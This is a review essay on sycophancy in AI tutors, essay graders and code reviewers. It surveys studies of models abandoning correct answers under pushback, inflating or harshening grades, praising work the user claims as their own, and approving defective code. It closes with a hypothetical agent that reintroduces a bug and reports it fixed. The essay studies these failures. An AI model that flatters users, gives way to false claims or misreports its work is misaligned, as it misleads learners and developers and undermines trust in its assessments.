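Kasneci and Kasneci do not present their result as an estimate of how often tutors in general give way. They tested two models, and the rates could change with the model version or the instructions. The misconceptions are synthetic, and the simulated student's replies come from fixed templates. Real students might give up after the first correction or argue for much longer than one turn.

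### What kind of insistence works

*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, supports the results on authority with evidence from school maths. It tested eleven models in simulated conversations that drew on both real and invented student reasoning. As in Arvin's experiment, a correct suggestion in the opening message raised the models' accuracy and a wrong one lowered it. After a model had answered correctly, an appeal to authority was especially likely to make it switch to the student's wrong answer, while pushback that gave reasons did the least harm.

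*Analysis of Sycophancy Across Questioning Styles* (Alonso Cancela, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, also found that a bare claim can sway a model more than an argument does. It tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, with users who defended common false beliefs, such as the idea that cats have nine lives. When the user claimed that experts agreed, Qwen3-32B gave a worse answer to 49% of the questions than it had given without pressure. An elaborate but faulty analogy did not significantly worsen any model's answers. Alonso Cancela suggests that an argument gives a model something to reason about, and that reasoning tends to lead it back to the right answer.

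The same thesis tested whether a speaker's status affects how often models endorse false claims. Qwen3-32B endorsed 41% of false claims when they came from a professor and 29% when they came from a first-year student. DeepSeek-V4-Flash endorsed 33% from either speaker, and Llama 3.3 70B endorsed about 20% from either. But the professor was "absolutely certain" and the student was guessing, so Qwen's result could reflect the speaker's confidence instead of their status. A language model scored all the answers, and nobody compared its scores with human judgements.

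*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to maths and medical questions. Rebuttals that cited invented sources were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This seems to conflict with the finding about arguments. But a false citation may work more like an appeal to authority than like an argument, because a model can check an analogy by thinking it through but can't check a reference without looking it up.

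SycEval reports sycophancy in 58% of cases, but this figure combines two kinds of change. The model moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. The first kind is usually welcome for a student, but it is still worrying, because a model that corrects itself only after someone objects may be responding to the objection rather than the maths.

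Models can give way even when the user offers no argument or alternative answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked "are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed only 4% to 11% of their answers after the same question, but 15% to 34% after explicit false claims. The tasks differ, so the two results don't prove that models have become less likely to give way.

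Students can also talk a tutor out of approving correct work. In the Princeton thesis, models judging a student's reasoning were most easily swayed when the student expressed doubt about a correct solution, and they then diagnosed misconceptions the student did not have. *TrussTutor-Bench*, the engineering test described earlier, found the same weakness in some models. This weakness would do most harm to able students who lack confidence, and training a tutor only to resist students who defend mistakes might not help them.

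### Newer models

Recent models still give way, but the measured rates range from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the test.

The highest figures come from multiple-choice questions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and Claude Opus 5 adopted 21%. These figures include good corrections as well as failures, because in half of the questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the user suggested the right one. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every right suggestion, it must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 accepted at most 42% of the wrong ones. But Opus 5 was also hard to correct, following a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The test was demanding, because the wrong suggestions were the ones that another model had found most plausible, and the models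 again had to answer with a letter alone.

At the other extreme, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older sycophancy test on four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. The test covered echoing the user's opinion, retracting an answer after pushback and accepting a false premise. The paper recorded no sycophancy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. However, one of the four models did the scoring, and each combination had only about 30 answers. Given how many failures GPT-5.2 overlooked when judging tutoring, a model judge's finding of no sycophancy is weak evidence.

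When SycEval was rerun on a newer model, the results depended heavily on the grader. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, challenged GPT-5.6 Luna on 400 of the original questions, using the strongest type of rebuttal. GPT-4o counted 47 answers that went from right to wrong, while Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 19 in the same set. The researchers also read 20 replies that Gemini had counted as changed but their own judge had cleared. Luna had kept its correct answer in 11 of them and properly corrected a wrong answer in the other 9. Right answers therefore seldom turned wrong, and even the figure of 19 is probably too high.

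Longer conversations are a harder test for models. In the main test by Pulipaka and colleagues, an AI-simulated user adapted to the model's replies over five messages. The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave way to pressure in 33% of the conversations on average, with a range of 14% to 46%. Across all the kinds of sycophancy in the test, 94% of the failures came after the first reply. EduFrameTrap's single round of pushback may therefore understate how often a persistent student could get a model to give way.

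These conversations were about everyday matters such as work, health and family, not lessons, and the researchers had favoured scenarios in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. Failures were least common in science and technology, the topics closest to tutoring. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the average rate of giving way from 33% to 5%, though it made most of the models colder towards the user. So these models can often hold their position when told to, and whether a tutor gives way to a student will depend a lot on the developer's instructions.

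## Inflated grades and praise

An AI system can give students too high an opinion of their work even when they don't argue with its feedback. It may give a weak essay a good mark or call an ordinary one insightful.

### Measuring inflation

The signed error measures how much an AI grader inflates scores. It is the average difference between the AI's scores and those of trained human graders, with plus and minus signs kept. The average error ignores the signs, so it measures only how far apart the scores are.

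- Signed error = average of (AI score − human score)
- Average error = average of |AI score − human score|

Invented scores for five essays, marked from 1 to 6, show how the two can come apart.

| Essay | Trained graders | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average error | | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Signed error | | +0.8 | 0 |

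System A ranks the essays almost as the human graders do but gives four of the five students an extra point. System B gives everyone a 4. It agrees less with the human graders than System A does, but its grades aren't inflated on average because its errors cancel out. It still gives the weakest essay two points too many.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a real case that resembles System B. Llama 3.1 70B scored the content of English learners' essays from 1 to 5. With the full rubric, its signed error was only +0.02, but its average error was 0.72. Its scores also varied less than the human scores.

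A high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out inflation either. System A's scores correlate at 0.97 with the human graders'. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

Feedback can be both kind and accurate. A tutor might write, "You've picked a good example, but you never say why it matters," next to a 3 that trained graders would also give. Praise is inflated when it credits students with something they haven't done. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in a rubric for feedback on programming answers. Feedback earns two points for naming something important that the student got right, one for a vague "Good job", and none for praising a mistake. Under this rubric, the tutor in the logic study described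 earlier would get no points for congratulating a student on a faulty double negation.

### Harsh graders and generous graders

Kucia and colleagues found that models mostly graded essays too harshly. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all open-weight models, on 39,697 essays from three public collections. Each model scored the essays once with a short prompt that only named the qualities to assess and once with the full rubric. In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score was below the human average. The gap ranged from 0.05 points on a 1-to-6 scale, for Llama 3.1 70B on American school essays, to 1.57 points on a 1-to-5 scale, for GPT-OSS 120B on essays by English learners.

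The models scored grammar and conventions such as spelling especially harshly. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored the English learners' grammar about a full point too low, but their cohesion (how well the text holds together) only 0.12 points too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts didn't describe the writers. Human raters make allowances for language learners, and a model without that information may score them by a native speaker's standard.

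Newer models can also be too strict. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested two versions each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models graded about 28 students' answers to seven questions from a university discrete mathematics exam. The default prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models initially gave too little credit in some cases for partly correct reasoning, so the researchers wrote a more liberal prompt that told them to credit valid ideas even if the notation or wording was imperfect.

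The liberal prompt reduced the average error of all six models. On the exam total, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 18.4 to 13.8. These drops are only indirect evidence that the default was too harsh, because none of the study's measures shows whether the models' grades were too high or too low. The liberal prompt didn't make every model better at telling strong students from weak ones. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, although with so few students that change could be partly chance.

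*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave near-perfect marks to most maths answers. The researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in casual language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The test left little room for inflated maths grades, because the maths answers contained no serious mistakes to overlook and had an average human score of 9 out of 10, so the models could overrate them by only about a point on average.

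The same two models marked essays down for their style, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. Llama scored the casually worded version of an essay 1.9 points out of 10 lower than the original, and Qwen scored it 1.2 points lower. Style made little difference in maths and programming, so a model's grading can be generous in one subject and harsh in another.

An AI grader can also be generous to weak work and harsh on strong work. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which AI models gave higher average marks than human markers in all but one case. Weak essays tended to gain marks and strong ones to lose them, and one essay's AI and human marks differed by 40 marks out of 100. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites the same pattern in marks for undergraduate psychology essays.

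When AI graders score weak essays higher than a human marker did, some of the gap would appear even with a second human marker. The essays with the lowest marks include some that the first marker underrated by chance, and another marker would usually score those higher. To show that AI graders are unusually soft on weak work, a study would have to compare them with a second person marking the same essays.

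### How instructions change the marks

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt affects an LLM's grading. They used two university-level exams for which two people had independently graded every student's work. The computer vision exam had 570 students and was out of 35 points, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and was out of about 65. The neutral prompt called the model "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict prompt called it "HARSH" and told it to give flawed work the lowest defensible score and never to give partial credit if the code doesn't run correctly.

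On the computer vision exam, the two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. With the neutral prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was only 1.64 points from their average. With the strict prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

The word "HARSH" caused little of this damage. Without the two rules, it changed the error of each of three models by less than two points. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR", Mistral Small 24B still failed to grade at all. An instructor who wants a stricter grader can therefore do much more harm by forbidding partial credit than by asking for strictness. The errors of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose much less, by only 1 to 2 points out of 35.

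On the machine learning exam, 15 of the 17 open-weight models graded too generously when given the neutral prompt. Qwen3-Coder-480B gave students 9.5 points too many on average. The strict prompt made seven models more accurate on this exam because it offset some of their grade inflation.

A lenient prompt made GPT-5.4's grading more accurate on one exam and less accurate on another. On the computer vision exam, the model normally marked students about 4.5 points too low, and the lenient prompt reduced its average error from 4.7 points to 2.7. On the machine learning exam, the same prompt raised its average error from 4.3 points to 8.3, nearly all of it from marks that were too high. No single wording is right for every exam, so an instructor has to compare the model's marks with human ones.

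Missed errors can also inflate grades. Gemini Flash-Lite marked the computer vision exam 1.8 points too low when it had the reference solution. Without the solution, it marked the exam 3.3 points too high, probably because it gave credit for code whose faults it no longer detected.

Marks can also change even when the instructions stay the same. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok and GPT grade 180 reports from a graduate software engineering course. When a model kept grading in the same conversation, its standards drifted away from the human graders'. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

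That paper recommends comparing the AI's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays and adjusting for the difference. In the invented example, this would work well for System A, whose scores are nearly all one point too high. Subtracting a constant wouldn't help System B, whose signed error is already zero. Averaging several scores from the same model wouldn't help either system, because repetition makes a biased score more stable without making it more accurate.

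### When the user wrote the work

In the grading studies, the models acted as graders. A model that marks an essay harshly in that role might still flatter a student who pastes in the same essay and adds "I wrote this."

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the original test of stated authorship in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence saying that the user had or had not written the text, or that the user liked or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the first one. The assistants were often more positive about the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

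This shows that the comments depended on more than the text, but it does not show that they were inflated. The baseline was the assistant's own first comment rather than a human score, so a more positive comment could have been closer to what the work deserved. The test also measured only how often comments became more positive, not how much more positive they became.

One test in Syco-bench, a later benchmark, presents an idea either as the user's or as someone else's. Models differ substantially in how much they favour the idea when it is presented as the user's. Scores on this test are only weakly related to scores on the benchmark's other tests, such as whether a model takes the user's side in an argument with a friend. This fits the earlier evidence that flattery and agreement with errors are separate behaviours.

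Other statements about authorship also affect a model's judgement. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes an experiment there in which models judged identical texts differently when given information about the author. The models were strongly biased against Chinese authors and generally trusted people more than they trusted other AI systems. People have similar biases. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites research in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, not a computer program, had written them. The university recommends asking for each evaluation twice, with and without the source. A student could ask for a second evaluation of an essay without saying who wrote it.

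*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) compared models' replies to a user's remark with and without "What do you think?" added at the end. All the models gave more undeserved praise when the question was added, often by describing ordinary remarks as unusually insightful. So asking for a judgement doesn't by itself make a model strict. A rubric and a scale may do more, though this experiment didn't test them.

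Newer models seem to resist some obvious requests for approval. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. In five of six model families, the newest models agreed less often when asked "Willow is the better choice, right?" than when asked the neutral question "Is Willow the better choice?" But when the user said they had already "settled on" a name, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 24 percentage points on average.

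The models also agreed more with tentative users. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?" and 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" If this carries over to schoolwork, an unsure student may get more agreement than one who openly seeks praise. However, neither name is a wrong choice, so these results don't show that the models would approve bad work.

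The difference in roles can't fully explain why some studies find harsh grading and others find generous grading. In the study of two computer science exams, the open-weight models had the same role and neutral prompt for both, but most graded too generously on only one. The kind of work, the rubric and the human graders' standards must matter too. Role could still explain why a model that grades harshly flatters students in conversation. To test this directly, researchers could give one model the same human-scored essays in both roles and ask for a mark each time. No published study seems to have done this.

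### Praise that changes with the student

Information about the student can also change a model's feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) play an English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class," and compared the words in the feedback.

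The models used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often for students described as Black than for students described as White, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. They used "great" and "love" more often for students described as unmotivated, and commented more on clarity and structure for those described as motivated. They also used "love" and "wonderful" more often for girls than for boys.

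Other descriptions of the students led the models to criticize the same essays more. The models commented more on errors and spelling when the writer was described as a low achiever, and gave the same work more praise when the writer was described as a high achiever. When the writer was described as an English learner or as Hispanic, they focused more on language and less on the essay's reasoning and evidence.

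To measure these shifts, the researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each description. They calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topics. Describing a student as Black raised the share for that list from about 1.0% to 2.9%, and describing one as unmotivated raised the share for its list from 5.8% to 10.1%. Some increase was bound to appear, because the researchers had chosen the words from the same feedback. The lists also contain words such as "diverse" and "historical", so these figures don't measure praise alone.

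The study didn't compare the feedback with human judgements of what each essay deserved, so it doesn't measure inflation directly. But if a model praises one student's essay but tells another student that the same essay lacks evidence, only the second student learns what to fix. Names associated with a race or gender, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. The risk is therefore probably greatest in software that adds details from school records to its prompts. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

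### Feedback from teaching assistants and a model

Human feedback varies in quality too. Chen and colleagues compared feedback from nine teaching assistants and o1, an older OpenAI model, on 90 student answers from an introductory Python course. The students had to explain a short piece of code in plain English. Each teaching assistant commented on 30 answers, and o1 commented on all 90. Three researchers scored the 360 comments without knowing which came from the model. They gave credit for praising appropriately, identifying a flaw, suggesting an improvement, not revealing the answer and sounding natural.

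The model averaged 8.5 out of 10, and the teaching assistants averaged 7.9. Individual assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and two were higher than the model's. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. Assistants who had taught the course for longer did not write better feedback.

In one comment from the study, praise replaced a correction. A student had described code line by line instead of giving its purpose, which was to print two numbers in order. The comment began "Super close!" and questioned only the student's use of the word "input". The raters gave it one point out of two for its praise and none for identifying the problem.

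The researchers also had o1 score all the comments. It rated its own comments higher than the researchers did and the assistants' comments lower. The criteria on which it overrated itself included identifying mistakes and recognising what the student had understood, which covers undeserved praise. The gap may reflect different preparation rather than favouritism, because the researchers had practised on 60 comments and discussed their disagreements, while o1 had only the written rubric. Either way, a developer who relied on a model to check its own feedback would probably miss some undeserved praise.

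## Approving flawed code

Code review usually ends in a decision about whether a change can go in, so a false approval can put a bug into a working product. Two rates describe how well a reviewer decides:

- False approval rate = P(reviewer accepts the code | the code is defective)
- False alarm rate = P(reviewer rejects the code | the code is sound)

These are the counterparts of over-validation and over-rejection in the logic study, and again neither means much alone.

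### One bug, three causes

Suppose an online shop delivers orders of 50 euros or more free of charge, and a programmer writes this function:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total > 50
```

The function is wrong for an order of exactly 50 euros, because the comparison should be `>=`. The programmer's tests use orders of 20 and 80 euros, so they pass.

An assistant reviews the function twice. In the neutral request, the user states the shop's rule and asks whether the function follows it. In the leading request, the user adds, "All the tests pass, so this is correct. Please confirm." If the assistant approves the function both times without mentioning the 50-euro order, it has probably not found the defect. If it reports the problem after the neutral request but not after the leading one, the leading request has changed its answer. It might also find the defect but play it down,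 writing, "An order of exactly 50 euros would still pay for delivery, but that will be rare. Approved."

The passing tests are some evidence that the function works, just as a student's guess is some evidence about the answer to an exam question. But the assistant has both the rule and the code, so it can compare them to determine whether the function is correct.

### What the request says about the code

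*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested leading requests about code smells. These are signs of poor design, such as an overly long method, that make code harder to maintain even if it runs correctly. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, rated the severity of four smells, with 175 code snippets for each smell.

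The researchers then repeated the request with a misleading claim that the code was clean. In one version the user was "100% confident" of this. In another, the code had passed an automated checking tool without warnings, and in the last it followed established design principles. They measured two things:

- Decision flip rate = verdicts that change when only the prompt changes ÷ all verdicts
- False alignment rate = incorrect agreements with the misleading claim ÷ all misleading prompts

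Both rates were highest for Qwen on Feature Envy, a smell in which a method depends too heavily on another class. Qwen changed 72.6% of its verdicts and had a false alignment rate of 100%, whichever claim it received. The false alignment rate was above 90% in most combinations of model, smell and claim, including all eight in which the model was told that the code had passed the checking tool.

The 100% rate is less serious than it sounds because it appears to count every answer of "none", including the correct ones. Only about 18% of the snippets contained a smell, so a rate that counted only incorrect agreements could not have reached 100%. If Qwen answered "none" for every snippet after the misleading claims, the 72.6% flip rate means that it had originally reported Feature Envy in 127 of the 175 snippets. The whole collection had only 42 real cases, so at least 85 of the flips replaced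 a false alarm with a correct verdict. The claims still did harm, because Qwen then missed every real case, but it had not been good at telling the two kinds of code apart before them. All three prompts also asked for the answer "none", so some of the effect may come from Qwen following an instruction.

Fahad and colleagues propose a prompt that makes the model gather evidence before it gives a verdict. The prompt describes the user's claim as unverified, takes the model through a checklist of structural signs, and tells it to judge severity by the signs it finds. With this prompt, Qwen's flip rate on Feature Envy fell to 20%. Across all code smells and both models, flip rates ranged from 12.5% to 46%.

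The models still made many errors with the new prompt. They missed between 37% and 65% of the real smells, depending on the smell and the model, and between 26% and 82% of the smells they reported weren't there. This was usually still better than under the misleading claims, though some of the gains came with more false alarms. On the Data Class smell, Qwen caught 35% of the real cases, up from 4% under the "100% confident" prompt, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 25% to 18%. The study doesn't give these accuracy figures for the neutral prompt, so it's unclear whether the new prompt is less accurate than a neutral one.

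A user can also sway a reviewer without asking for a particular answer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with security vulnerabilities, along with the repaired version of each, and varied only the text that came with the code. Some of this text attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a new junior developer. Some reported that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable. Some framed the task, for instance by stressing either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability.

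Framing had the largest and most consistent effect. The average gap in detection between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33% of the neutral detection rate for framing, 24% for an earlier verdict and 18% for the author. These averages also include tests on Java and Python code. All eight models caught more vulnerabilities when the framing was alarming, but their reactions to the other statements varied. GPT-5.2, for example, caught fewer when the analysis had supposedly marked the code vulnerable.

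The table shows how many percentage points the rates changed when an alarming statement replaced a reassuring one.

| Model | Stated consequences: vulnerable code flagged | Stated consequences: repaired code flagged | Earlier verdict: vulnerable code flagged | Earlier verdict: repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +21 | +22 | −9 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14 | +19 | +28 | +32 |
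| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 | +21 | +4 | +5 |

The rates at which the models flagged vulnerable and repaired functions rose and fell together, almost point for point, across all the models and statements. The statements changed how ready the models were to object, but not how well they could tell vulnerable code from repaired code. If the warnings had made the models examine the code more carefully, the models would have flagged more vulnerable functions without a similar increase in the number of repaired ones they flagged.

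The models' explanations support this reading. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a security engineer had written them. Its explanations named the real problem in two cases, were partly right in two and were wrong in five. However, the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones even when they were told nothing about the author. Half of the functions in the set were repaired, and so were about half of those the models flagged.

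Claims about specific lines of code have a different effect, because a model can check them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes styled as output from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a safety check was present, and others were false alarms that one was missing. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each kind with that of accurate notes on the same parts of the code.

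With false assurances, the share of real vulnerabilities that a model caught fell by as much as 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model tended to look for the check and find it, but it had no reason to look when a note said the check was there. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

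When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually detect a false assurance but often hadn't checked for one. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success with false alarms probably came from a general tendency to reject warnings.

These results qualify the finding that context changes only a model's readiness to object. If that were its only effect, false assurances and false alarms should sway verdicts about equally. Liu and Gao predicted that assurances would sway them more, and six of the seven new models they then tested fitted the prediction. This may be because a model can check a claim about a specific line against the code, but can't check a claim about the author's job.

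Their attempts at a remedy suggest that a prompt's gains can shrink on new code. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions from 64% to 82%, but on a new set of functions only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Fahad and colleagues did not repeat their test on a second collection of code, so their gains may shrink too. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. When deepseek-chat received a list of the claims that the code contradicted, its accuracy on new functions rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and could be chance.

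### Bugs that reviewers do not find

Current models miss very few bugs in short programs with written requirements. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on small Python and Java programs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs.

Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, are much harder to review. A change can run across several files, and the reviewer may need to know how the rest of the project works. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. The best reviewer detected about a third of the defects. The best two, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and revised their own reviews, found nearly half of the most serious defects but only about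 a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected only 8.1% of the defects, although the AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that evaluated the tool by the usefulness of its comments could easily overestimate how many defects it catches.

These figures probably exaggerate how many defects AI reviewers miss in ordinary work. All 174 defects had already got past whatever review the developers did, so few are likely to be easy to spot. The models are also several generations old. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews with the comments that engineers wrote on 350 pull requests. That comparison can show whether an AI reviewer raises the same points as people, but not how many defects both missed.

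*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents find bugs across whole projects. The researchers took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already in the code that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% of the bugs.

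The remaining 79% are missed errors rather than false approvals, because the agents weren't approving a particular change. But with so many misses, a clean report can be weak evidence that code is free of bugs. When the researchers asked an agent to audit a whole project in one session, it found less than 1% of the bugs. They got the higher figures by splitting each project into small groups of files and running a separate session on each group.

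Only 6.7% of the best configuration's 8,285 findings matched a bug on the list. This doesn't mean that the others were false, because the list contains only the bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months. From the pace of the fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A perfect system that reported exactly those bugs would still match the list only 26% to 47% of the time:

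- 2,457 ÷ 9,400 ≈ 26%
- 2,457 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 47%

The researchers also had other models try to demonstrate a sample of the findings with working examples. These judges confirmed 84% of the findings not on the list. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the two agreed 93% of the time when both reached a verdict. At these rates, about 7 of every 100 findings would match the list, 78 would be real bugs that weren't on it, and 15 would be false.

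A real bug may still not be worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents reported would stay unfixed for at least ten years. Local mistakes, such as the wrong comparison in the delivery function, made up 19% of the agents' findings but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed a program's failure to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support. These failures made up 18% of their fixes and 8% of the agents' findings.

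### Bugs that reviewers find and approve

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides evidence that AI reviewers sometimes describe a defect and approve the code anyway. The study used 90 changes that coding agents wrote to resolve reported issues in Django, a web framework. Every change had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run their own tests.

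| Model | Wrong changes approved, low effort | Wrong changes approved, high effort | Correct changes rejected, low effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 11% |

All three models did better with more effort, but even at the best setting, the model approved 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without reasoning about them first, and 6 of those were wrong. The request was neutral and did not identify the author, so these approvals were probably not attempts to please somebody.

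Including the reviews at medium effort, the models wrongly approved a change 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the feedback named the defect that made the change wrong, and in another 64 it described part of the defect. Only 106 raised no concern. Language models classified the feedback and nobody checked their work, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Another model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the reported issue did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. In the delivery function example, this would be like not telling the reviewer what should happen at exactly 50 euros. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six changes, and the reviewers were least likely to approve those.

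Even an imperfect reviewer improves the code that gets through. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming changes is wrong, accepting only those that Opus approves at medium effort would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%. About one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong, so a team would also need good tests.

### Needless objections

A reviewer can catch more defects by objecting more often, but developers then have to deal with the false alarms, and they may have little time to do so. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most of the comments from AI reviewers. Such field data show what developers do with the comments, but not which defects the reviewer missed.

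What a prompt asks for can affect how often an AI reviewer rejects code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines the biases that arise when a prompt asks for explanations and fixes. In an experiment by Jin and Chen, models rejected 42% of supposedly correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 61% when they also had to explain and fix the code. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models, which rejected 10.6% and 16.0%. An initial check had removed programs with doubtful labels from Farrag's test.

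Many of those objections turned out to be justified. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that the benchmarks had labelled correct, including Java programs that failed on very large numbers. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rate fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in the programs that the models had rejected. Similarly, in 18 of the 27 cases in the Django study where a model rejected a change counted as correct, it had pointed to a real flaw that the project's official fix shared.

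False alarms remain common in some kinds of code. Farrag cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

Asking for an explanation and a fix may be worth a few extra false alarms. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, this would add about two rejections of correct programs and supply about nine fixes that pass the tests. Fixes for code that was already correct are riskier because, with the corrected labels, 29% of them failed the tests or did not run. A developer who accepts one without testing it could break a working program.

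## Carrying out a request that rests on a mistake

A coding agent can go along with a user's mistake by changing the code. Suppose the online shop's delivery function used to charge delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros, and a colleague corrected it on Monday. On Tuesday, a user who doesn't know this tells an agent, "Customers with 50-euro orders are paying for delivery. Please fix it." The agent loosens the comparison again, so that 49-euro orders also get free delivery, and reports that it has fixed the problem. A chatbot that made the same error would have written a sentence the user could question, but this user sees only the kind of change they asked for.

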